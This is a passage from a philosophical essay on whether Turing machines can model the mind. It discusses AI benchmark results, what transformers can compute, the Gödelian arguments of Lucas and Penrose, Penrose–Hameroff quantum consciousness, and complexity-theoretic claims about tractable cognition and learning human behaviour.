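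Practical work is harder to test, because a job involves many small decisions and it is often unclear what the client wants. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts a project as a success if the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for employees. AI is still worse than skilled people at practical work, though the gap is closing fast.

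### Learning a language

Language models write fluently, but they typically learn from far more text than children do. Children acquire their first language from fewer than 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues, who organised the first BabyLM Challenge in 2023, estimated that large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times more. The challenge limits teams to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter version.

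Small models can learn a lot of grammar from this much text. The best approach in the 2024 round trained a model both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. The organisers also invited models that learned from images as well as text, since children can see what people are talking about, but none of those entries beat the organisers' baselines.

The difference in data is evidence that children and large models learn differently, but much weaker evidence that children do something no Turing machine could do. Children's brains have structure that evolved before they were born, and children can ask questions and act on the answers. Engineers might give a program similar advantages, and nobody has shown that it is impossible for a program to learn from a child's experience.

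### What a failure would prove

Even if every existing AI model miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture, the task would still be computable. A picture of a million pixels, with 24 bits for the colour of each, can take only finitely many forms, though their number has over seven million digits. In principle, a Turing machine could store every such picture with the correct count and look up the answer. The same is true of any test with finitely many possible questions, provided each has a correct answer, so no failure on such a test can reveal a function that is beyond the Turing machine.

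Nobody could build this table, so the argument doesn't show what resources a task would require in practice. A task might be computable but need more time or memory than the universe could provide, and some theorists argue that human-like AI is intractable in this way. A low score doesn't establish such intractability, because it reflects one program with one training history, and sometimes one way of running the test, as happened with ARC-AGI-3.

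A program's failure at a task does not show that the machine running it can't do that task. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, trained a video model on recordings of command-line sessions to predict what would appear on the screen after a command. The model drew readable text but was very bad at sums, and got 4% of the symbolic test items right. Yet the computer running the model was doing an enormous amount of arithmetic correctly, because running a neural network requires it.

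Zhuge and colleagues then changed the prompts without changing the model, and the score rose to 83%. They concluded that the model was good at displaying what a prompt described, and did not think it had become able to reason. The higher score was therefore not evidence that the model could calculate.

### What a transformer can compute

So far we have treated AI models as programs for a Turing machine, but we can also ask what the network itself can compute. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed number of layers. Each layer updates every list with information from other lists, giving more weight to those it scores as more relevant, and then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model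 produces one new token.

The network has the same number of layers for a short question as for a long one, so although it can do many operations in parallel, it can do only a fixed number in sequence in a single pass. A Turing machine can take as many steps as the problem needs.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in 2023. They assumed that the network has a fixed number of layers and that the number of bits in each of its internal values grows only as the logarithm of the input length. A single pass can then solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits with fixed depth and polynomially many gates, where a gate may take a majority vote among its inputs. Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, treats this limit as a general drawback of parallel design, because engineers can train such networks efficiently only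 if the parts do not have to wait for each other.

TC⁰ circuits can add and multiply. But suppose someone shuffles five cups repeatedly, and the task is to say where each cup ends up. The obvious method is to follow the shuffles in order. Most theorists believe that no TC⁰ circuits can solve this problem for sequences of every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a transformer cannot solve it for every length in one pass either. A particular model may still manage two hundred shuffles, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit.

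When the model can write intermediate steps, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so later passes can use the results of earlier ones. Garrison argues that any system can simulate a universal Turing machine if it can keep updating a state and reliably look up its earlier states. The system keeps a log in place of a tape. Each entry records a cell, the symbol the machine wrote there and the time. To read a cell, the system looks up the latest entry for it.

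With 1011 on its tape, the adding machine from earlier changes the last digit, in cell four, to 0 at step six and moves left to cell three. To simulate step seven, a model needs the digit in cell three. The latest entry for that cell dates from step three, when the head passed over it and wrote the same 1 back. The model writes a new entry that puts 0 in cell three, and moves to cell two. The latest entry there gives a 0, so the model replaces it with a 1 and halts. Reading the latest entry for each cell gives 1100. The model never has to work out more than one step of the calculation at a time.

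The power that written steps add depends on how many the model may take. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in a 2024 paper that the steps add little if their number grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. If the number can grow in proportion to the input, a slightly modified transformer can solve problems like the one about the cups. If it can grow as any polynomial, such transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual standard of tractability. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinković had earlier proved that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, but they assumed unlimited steps and numbers of unlimited precision.

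Real models have neither, and they can process only a limited amount of text at once. But laptops also have finite memory, and people still usefully describe them as universal machines. More importantly, these theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

Some of Kelly and colleagues' results fit this theory well. When they reduced the amount of reasoning that Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its strict score on mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Writing out steps helps with problems that are solved in steps, but if the network has failed to detect a mug behind another mug, more reasoning about the mugs it did detect is unlikely to help.

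The theory also complicates Pineda's claim that neural networks are Turing machines. A single pass of a transformer is weaker than a Turing machine, so its failures are not evidence about what Turing machines can do. A transformer that keeps notes is much closer to Turing's clerk with a notebook. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that works almost exactly this way. Its agents play ARC-AGI-3 games while writing confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files, and the system does not train the network's weights on those games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with no internet access and a single graphics card.

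### Could persistent failures still count?

A critic can grant all this and argue from the pattern of failures. Suppose that programs of many designs kept failing at the same tasks for decades, while people and animals found them easy and more data and faster hardware made little difference. Each failure could be explained away separately, but at some point it would be more reasonable to blame what the programs have in common, which is that they run on Turing machines. Scientists often reason this way without a proof of impossibility. The failures would count as evidence against the Turing machine as a model of the mind to the extent that we would expect them more if the model were bad than if it were good.

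Turing chose printed text as the format for his machine, and Pineda points out that pictures, gestures and sounds therefore have to become strings of digits before a computer can use them. Pineda doubts that people or animals face this problem. His theory suggests that computers should be better at mathematics than at vision, as Kelly and colleagues found. The models also share some weaknesses. In one family of four spatial questions, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced only eleven failures. The models come from three companies, so carelessness at one company cannot explain the pattern.

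But the pattern has not persisted. The strict score on visual questions rose from 73.9% with GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 30.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% with Claude Fable 5.2. These gains did not require a model of computing other than the Turing machine. The failure on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed at least as deep, lasted about half a year. Shared blind spots also have a more ordinary explanation, since the companies use similar networks and training data.

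Many of the remaining errors look more like slips than missing abilities. If a model lacked the ability that a family of questions tests, it would tend to fail the whole family. But Kelly and colleagues found that failing one question only weakly predicted failing others in the same family. Most families with any failure had just one troublesome question.

Better evidence would be a task on which digital systems stopped improving despite new designs and training, but another kind of device succeeded with comparable training. The brain is a poor choice for that device because it also differs from a data centre in its body, upbringing and evolutionary history, so its successes don't show that its kind of processing is the cause.

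### What a success would prove

If a program does a task, the task is computable with available resources. This gives some support to Newell and Simon's claim that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligent action. The support is limited because they had in mind symbols for things like queens and pawns, whereas the symbols a computer manipulates when it runs a transformer mostly stand for the strengths of connections.

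A model's success at a task doesn't show that people do it in the same way. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own algebraic shorthand, with entries for coordinates, lengths and planned moves. The human players had no scratch pad, so they and the model might need the same number of actions but work quite differently. A theory of the mind should also predict which questions people find hard. A theory that modelled people on these systems would predict that people find deduction easy and counting mugs hard.

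None of these scores measures experience, so Pineda can still hold that computers know and feel "as much as carving tools, pens and the printing press". But if no success could show that a machine understands what it is doing, then the failures of earlier machines were not evidence that they lacked understanding. Pineda would have to argue that machines don't understand on grounds other than their failures.

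## Whether people can do what no Turing machine can

A theorem might show that a task is beyond every Turing machine, but a low test score can't. Pineda raises the possibility that minds compute functions that no Turing machine can, but gives no example. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tried to give one, arguing from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem that for any machine, people can recognise as true some sentence of arithmetic that the machine can never prove.

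### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, exact enough that a machine can check every step of a proof. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that no consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic can prove every true sentence of arithmetic.

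Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers, so that "this sentence has a proof in system F" becomes a statement about numbers. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in F". If F proved G, it could also prove by arithmetic that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F also cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Feferman notes in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* that Peano arithmetic itself proves that G is true exactly when F is consistent.

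Penrose prefers a version about halting, which uses the same method as the proof that no Turing machine solves the halting problem. It assumes a procedure A that stops only if the program it is checking runs for ever, though A may miss some such programs. A program that runs A on its own code will then run for ever, but A will never detect this. We can work it out because we have assumed that A makes no mistakes.

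### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and starting assumptions, so the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine cannot produce.
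3. A person can see that the Gödel sentence is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas accepted that engineers could build a machine to imitate any one piece of mind-like behaviour, but denied that one machine could imitate all of it. If they take a Gödel sentence that the machine's system cannot prove and add it as an axiom, they get a new system with a new Gödel sentence. Even a rule that adds an infinite series of Gödel sentences leaves a further one unproved. Turing had already objected that a person only outdoes one machine at a time, and that another machine may do better. Lucas answered that the dispute is about whether minds and machines are the same, so even one trivial difference is enough to show that they are not.

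Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and expanded it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by using a "knowably sound algorithm", meaning a procedure they could know to yield only truths.

Premise 2 is Gödel's theorem, so the dispute is about premises 1 and 3. Against premise 1, the logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved sentences provisionally and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas replied that if the machine follows rules in doing this, Gödel's method applies to it too. But the sentences that such a machine accepts and never withdraws need not be the theorems of any formal system. For example, a machine could answer "never halts" for every program and change its answer if it later sees the program halt. Each of its answers is eventually right, although no Turing machine can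 list all the programs that never halt. But nobody can tell in general when an answer is final. Since mathematicians also change their minds, their settled opinions might not be the theorems of any formal system, even if mathematicians were machines.

### Seeing that a system is consistent

Hilary Putnam made the standard objection to premise 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this conditional too. A person can therefore outdo the machine only by knowing that F is consistent. Stern (2018), in *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?*, considers it arguably too much to assume that even an idealised mind could always know this.

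Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent and therefore accept its Gödel sentence. But a machine that works in a stronger system, such as standard set theory, can also prove that sentence. The harder cases are systems whose consistency is in doubt. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain mechanical check. If it were false, Peano arithmetic could refute it by calculating a counterexample, so the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote, nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent.

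The ability to tell whether *any* given system is consistent would be enough to solve the halting problem. Lucas and Penrose can't assume that people have this ability, because it is what they are trying to prove.

Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, so the theorem does not apply to it. Lucas replied that people don't assert just anything, and withdraw a claim when they find it leads to a contradiction. He concluded that they are fallible rather than inconsistent. This seems a fair description of mathematicians, but people who try to avoid contradictions may still have some they haven't noticed. Gottlob Frege's axioms for logic and sets seemed safe until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. One could also program a machine to revise its axioms whenever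 it finds a contradiction, so this habit does not distinguish people from machines.

### Machines that do not know their own program

Another objection is that we may be Turing machines without knowing which ones. The philosopher Benacerraf (2003) raised this possibility in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, first published in 1967. A program F that captures a person's mathematical reasoning might be as complicated as the brain, and the person might read through it without being able to tell whether it is consistent.

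Lucas (1968), in *Satan stultified*, replied that his argument is a scheme for refuting any particular machine a mechanist proposes, so the mechanist must first propose one. But a mechanist can have good reason to think that some machine is equivalent to the mind without being able to say which, just as one can have good reason to think that a lottery has a winner without being able to name the winner. And if a mechanist happened to propose the right program, Lucas would still have to see that it was consistent.

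Penrose tried to close this gap in *Shadows of the Mind*. He argued that we could see that F was sound, because F would consist of axioms we find true and rules we find valid, and mathematicians do not rely on rules they think dubious. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a brain would not look like a list of axioms and rules. Logicians can construct a formal system equivalent to the simulation, but its rules might be as hard to understand as the brain itself.

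Penrose (1996) answered that he had wanted to show only that such an unknowable algorithm was very unlikely. He argued that natural selection could hardly have produced a procedure for advanced set theory, since our ancestors had no use for one, and that it had more plausibly favoured a general capacity for understanding. This may well be right, but it doesn't show that the capacity is uncomputable. A general ability to reason about new problems could have been useful to our ancestors, and later to set theorists, whether or not a Turing machine could have it.

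### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine even in pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number equations can't be settled by any proof the human mind can conceive, or both.

Suppose that an idealised human mind proves only truths, and that some formal system F proves exactly the same sentences as this mind. Then F is consistent, so there is a true sentence that F does not prove. The mind does not prove this sentence either, and it does not prove the negation, because the negation is false. So if the mind is a machine, there are mathematical truths it can never prove. Gödel believed that the mind is not a machine and that no such truths exist, but he did not think he had proved this.

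Koellner tests these claims in a formal theory called EAT, which the logician William Reinhardt developed. EAT has axioms for arithmetic, for truth and for what an idealised mind can prove. This mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including many with more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It knows whatever follows from what it knows, it is never wrong, and whenever it knows something it knows that it does. Koellner grants all this to give Lucas and Penrose the best chance of success. Gödel's disjunction is provable in EAT, but the claim that the mind surpasses every machine is not:

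| Claim about the idealised mind | Result in EAT |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the mind proves | Consistent (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some Turing machine does so | Consistent (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the mind knows to be its equal | Contradictory (Reinhardt) |

So an idealised mind could know that it was equivalent to a Turing machine, as long as it did not know which one. This makes Benacerraf's possibility precise. Deriving the opposite from Gödel's theorem requires assumptions beyond those in EAT, and Lucas and the early Penrose did not state any.

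### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which most reviewers missed. It doesn't require anyone to inspect a formal system and see that it is sound. Put in the first person, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people can use. In short, "I am F".
2. I trust these methods, so on this supposition F proves only truths. So does F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.
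3. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should be able to derive whatever I can derive from it.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to every other formal system.

Chalmers found this much more challenging than the earlier arguments, but thought the problem was in step 2, where I assume that my own reasoning is sound. Consider the sentence S, "I do not believe S". If I believed S, I would also believe that I believed it, which contradicts S, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. Suppose I am certain that my beliefs are consistent. Then I can conclude that I do not believe S. But that conclusion is S, so I now believe S, and my beliefs are inconsistent. I reached this contradiction without assuming that I am a machine.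 Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but can't know it beyond all doubt, and that Penrose blamed the wrong assumption for the contradiction.

Penrose replied that the paradox disappears if one considers only claims that a particular computation never halts. S is not such a claim. An imaginary oracle that gave the right verdict on every such claim, and asserted nothing else, could trust itself without contradiction. This is true of the oracle, but Penrose's argument also uses the axiom "I am F", which is not a claim about halting either. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to all sentences, which would make its premises inconsistent.

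Whether Penrose's argument can be repaired depends on how one treats paradoxical sentences such as "this sentence is not true". Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018) uses a theory called DTK, which allows sentences about truth to refer to one another but does not count all of them as definitely true or false. Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, which can neither prove nor refute either half of Gödel's disjunction. Corradini and Galvan's *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024) gets further by including sentences that are not purely mathematical. It finds that no formal system matches the mind on both kinds of sentence, but that a machine might be better than the mind at arithmetic.

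Stern derives the conclusion that the mind is not a machine from a different theory of truth. This theory has two serious drawbacks. It proves some sentences that it also classes as not true, and it cannot prove that the conclusion about the mind is true. It would also be strange if the right account of the brain depended on what one says about the liar paradox. We seem to learn more from these results about the concepts of truth and proof than about people.

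In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Feferman agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind was extremely implausible. He listed a series of logical errors in the book and thought Penrose could correct them without changing his case, but he also thought the case added nothing to the view they shared. Feferman's own reason was that mathematicians do not search mechanically through possible proofs. They rely on insight, experience and rules of thumb, and check the details afterwards. This is a good objection to one picture of mathematical thought, but a program need not search mechanically either, as the AI proofs of 2026 show.

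### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Lucas and Penrose argued about what minds can do in principle, and observing what people do could not prove their case. Everything a person says and does in a lifetime, described to any fixed precision, makes a finite record. Some Turing machine can reproduce that record from a stored copy, as with the table of pictures and answers in the previous section. Changing finitely many values of an uncomputable function never makes it computable, so its uncomputability depends on infinitely many of them.

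A machine can match a person's answers without storing a copy of them, which may seem like cheating. Suppose someone correctly says whether each of a million programs halts. A Turing machine could give the same answers if its own program included the number of those programs that halt, which takes at most 20 binary digits to write. The machine would run all million programs side by side until that many had halted, then report that the rest never would. This might take far longer than the age of the universe, but the definition of computability sets no limit on time.

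It would also be hard to check the person's answers. If they said a program halts, we could in principle confirm it by running the program. If they said it never halts, we would need a proof, and a machine searching through all possible proofs would eventually find the same one. If someone still kept giving right answers quickly, with no method that anyone could discover, we might reasonably suspect that no ordinary computation was responsible. But this would be an inference to the best explanation, and nobody is known to have such an ability.

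### What physics could show

A physical theory could provide better evidence. Physicists have only finitely many observations of the planets, but they accept equations that apply at every moment because the equations explain so much. They might similarly accept a law under which some physical process computes a function that no Turing machine can. To apply the law to the mind, they would also need evidence that the brain uses this process and that the process affects what people think.

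Known physics offers no clear example of a process that does what no Turing machine can. In ordinary cases, a Turing machine can calculate the probabilities that quantum theory predicts to any desired accuracy. The outcomes may be random, but randomness would not help a mathematician recognise truths. Proofs of undecidability in physical models do not provide a clear example either. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands note that these proofs all rely on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, which may not exist in nature.

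Penrose therefore looks to physics that nobody has worked out yet, where quantum and classical theory meet. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition of two places, but when physicists measure its position they find it in only one. The standard theory does not explain exactly how or when this "collapse" happens. Penrose proposes that gravity causes it. In his proposal, the two places correspond to two slightly different shapes of space and time, and a superposition of these shapes is unstable. It lasts for about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A collapse after a fortieth of a second, for example, requires an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Penrose suggests that an uncomputable rule, rather than pure chance, determines the outcome.

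The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help cells keep their shape and move material around. In the theory he developed with Penrose, called orchestrated objective reduction, proteins in the microtubules of many neurons enter a shared superposition, and each collapse produces a moment of conscious experience.

The main physical objection is that the brain is warm and wet, so collisions with surrounding molecules quickly destroy superpositions. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas neurons work on a scale of milliseconds. Hameroff and two colleagues replied that Tegmark had not modelled their proposal correctly. They estimated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and needed further assumptions about how the cell shields its microtubules to reach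 the times the theory requires.

The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland also raised a biological objection. Colchicine, a drug for gout, breaks up microtubules but does not make patients unconscious. Little of the drug reaches the brain, however, which weakens the objection. Penrose and Hameroff called their critics' arguments highly misleading and in some respects factually wrong. Chalmers has a more general doubt, that it is just as mysterious why a quantum collapse should produce experience as why a computation should. Better data on microtubules would not remove this doubt.

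Recent experiments have tested parts of the proposal. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy for the faint radiation that one simple model of gravitational collapse predicts. They found none beyond the expected background, which rules out the simplest version of that model but not Penrose's own version, which does not predict the radiation. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that molecules in microtubules emit ultraviolet light collectively. This quantum effect persists at room temperature, but for far less time than the proposal requires.

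Also in 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic gas. The rats took about a minute longer than usual to lose consciousness. This suggests that microtubules are involved in how anaesthetics work, but the result also fits an ordinary chemical explanation, because neurons depend on microtubules for transport.

None of these experiments tests whether collapse is uncomputable. No list of measured outcomes could show that it is, because some computable rule fits any finite list. Penrose would need to state the uncomputable rule as part of a theory whose other predictions had been confirmed, and he has not yet found such a theory.

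## Whether thinking is too costly or too open-ended to compute

A Turing machine might be able to compute everything people can but take far too long. A machine that needed a billion years to recognise a face would be a poor model of someone who does it in under a second. Some critics instead think that working out what matters in a situation is not a definite problem, so there is nothing for a machine to compute.

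### How costs grow

Suppose that one method takes n² steps to solve a problem with n parts, and another takes 2ⁿ. At a billion steps a second, the times would be:

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.4 microseconds | about 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

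With the 2ⁿ method, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because each extra part doubles the work.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if one can translate every problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for any one NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

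NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a method that is very slow in the worst case can still be useful. Ladha and colleagues discuss linear programming, which covers problems such as maximizing a factory's output with limited materials. The simplex method, introduced in 1947, can take about 2ⁿ steps on these problems, but the inputs that slow it this much are rare, and businesses have relied on it for decades.

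A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, concludes that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do, because its results mostly concern fully general solutions in the limit. This goes too far, since if a theorist claims that people solve an NP-hard problem, it is fair to ask which inputs people can handle.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Marcello Frixione in 2001 and Iris van Rooij in 2008 argued that the time and resources a computation needs should constrain theories of the mind. According to the tractable cognition thesis, people have only the mental abilities they can exercise in a realistic time with the resources they have, so a theory of a human ability is implausible if computing that ability would take too long. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* bases the thesis on the fact that people are finite. They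 are finite whether thinking happens only in the brain or also involves the body and its surroundings, so embodied theories face the same constraint.

In 1998 Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt made precise the idea that people believe whatever makes their beliefs most coherent. Some pairs of beliefs fit together, such as "the butler did it" and "the butler's fingerprints are on the knife", while others conflict, such as "the butler did it" and "the butler was in Paris". Each pair has a weight. A detective has to accept some beliefs and reject the rest. A pair that fits adds its weight to the score if the detective accepts both beliefs or rejects both, and a conflicting pair adds its weight if the detective accepts one and rejects the other. The most coherent choice is the one with the highest score.

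With 100 beliefs, there are about 10³⁰ ways to choose which to accept, and finding the best one is NP-hard in general. But suppose only five pairs conflict. The detective can pick one belief from each pair, which gives at most five beliefs and 32 ways of accepting or rejecting them. Once those are settled, the remaining constraints only favour treating two beliefs alike, or accepting or rejecting a particular belief. Standard algorithms can quickly find the best way to divide such a network into accepted and rejected beliefs. So the detective needs at most 32 quick calculations instead of about 10³⁰ comparisons, and more beliefs add little work as long as there are few conflicts.

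The restricted theory is also better psychology because it is testable. It predicts that people will slow down or make mistakes as conflicts multiply, even if the number of beliefs stays the same. Van Rooij argued in 2008 that theories of this kind should count as tractable, even though the computation they require still grows very rapidly with the number of conflicts.

The reply that people only approximate the most coherent set of beliefs is less helpful. A rough approximation is easy, since tossing a coin for each belief achieves half of the total weight on average. But two sets of beliefs can have nearly the same score, with different conclusions about who the murderer is.

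None of this is an objection to the Turing machine itself. If a theory implies that people solve an NP-hard problem in full, the theory is probably wrong, because brains have limited time too. Computing time would be an objection to the Turing machine only if people could quickly and reliably solve a problem of any size that is intractable for the machine, and nobody has found such a problem.

### A theorem about learning to be human

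The amount of computation required may instead be an obstacle to building a mind. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who trains a program on examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s, coded as a string of up to n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a probability distribution D. Dr. Ingenia gets perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future, but the finished program must fit into K bits.

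The standard for success is very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. A program that chose at random would succeed with probability |B_s|/|B|. The trained program A only has to do slightly better:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

For example, if two of eight behaviours would be human-like, a random choice is human-like 25% of the time, and a 26% success rate would be enough. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The learning method may also fail much of the time, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than that.

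Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable by connecting it to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each example pairs a string of n bits with a single bit. We know in advance that either some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts the single bit correctly, or no program that small does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to decide which is true. Hirahara (2022) had proved this problem NP-hard in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

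Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each string as a situation and each bit as a behaviour. We would run the method many times, test the resulting programs on fresh examples and keep the best. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there is almost certainly none. This procedure would quickly solve an NP-hard problem. The proof therefore assumes that no fast algorithm can solve every problem in NP, even one that uses randomness and is occasionally wrong. This assumption is slightly stronger than P differing from NP, but most experts believe it too.

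Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that only look human. They say these systems will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations", however much they improve. But they assume throughout that a computation, perhaps a fast one, produces human behaviour, and argue only that engineers can't find it by learning from data.

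### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes its meaning during the proof. It starts as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on the strange data in Perfect-vs-Chance, and then there would be no contradiction.

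Guerzhoy argues that if the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also work for telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The mathematics would be the same, yet this task is trivially easy to learn. An argument that a particular logical formula must be hard to satisfy because the general problem is NP-hard would have the same flaw, since a fast method exists when each condition in the formula involves only two variables.

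This objection seems decisive against the theorem's main claim. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that human behaviour can't be learned, and does not claim to have shown that it can.

Hirahara's hard cases also look nothing like human behaviour. Where a short perfect program exists, the bit to predict depends on whether an odd or even number of certain bits in the string are 1. Ordinary algebra easily finds a rule that fits the examples, but it is hard to tell whether the rule has a very short description. Any rule of this kind can be written in about n bits, the length of a single situation's description, so these cases stop being hard if the program may be somewhat longer than that. Real AI models are vastly longer.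 If modern cryptography is secure, no program of any size could feasibly learn certain other patterns, but one would still have to show that those patterns matter in human behaviour.

A defender might try to do this by pointing out that people can carry out any algorithm, including one that encrypts messages. Guerzhoy replies that people would often use pen and paper for such work, and that the task may become easier to learn if the data include their written steps. If the data left out the steps and the secret key, nobody could predict the output, but we would learn nothing interesting about minds from this.

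The 2024 paper also suggests its own reply, that human thinking is general and can deal with an unlimited range of situations. But an unlimited range can still be highly structured. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and they are far from arbitrary strings.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even this low standard for success. Yet a language model choosing among perhaps 100,000 tokens picks the one a person wrote far more often than once in 100,000 tries. They could correctly answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, but then it does not support a prediction about the next few decades.

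Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that physical processes on Earth did produce creatures with language, so if producing them were intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy omits the possibility that evolution solved an easier special case of the general problem, which would fit the paper's earlier argument better. Evolution also had billions of years and did not learn from recordings of human behaviour, so its success is weak evidence of how quickly engineers could succeed.

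### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. The best published algorithms used to take roughly 1.307ⁿ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers might lower the base but could never avoid exponential growth. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, whose core algorithm came from a Claude model.

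The "o(n)" in that title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, but the time may still grow faster than any polynomial. As an illustration, a method that took 2 to the power √n steps would need about a thousand steps for 100 variables and about 10³⁰ for 10,000. P versus NP therefore remains open, and NP-hard problems are still NP-hard.

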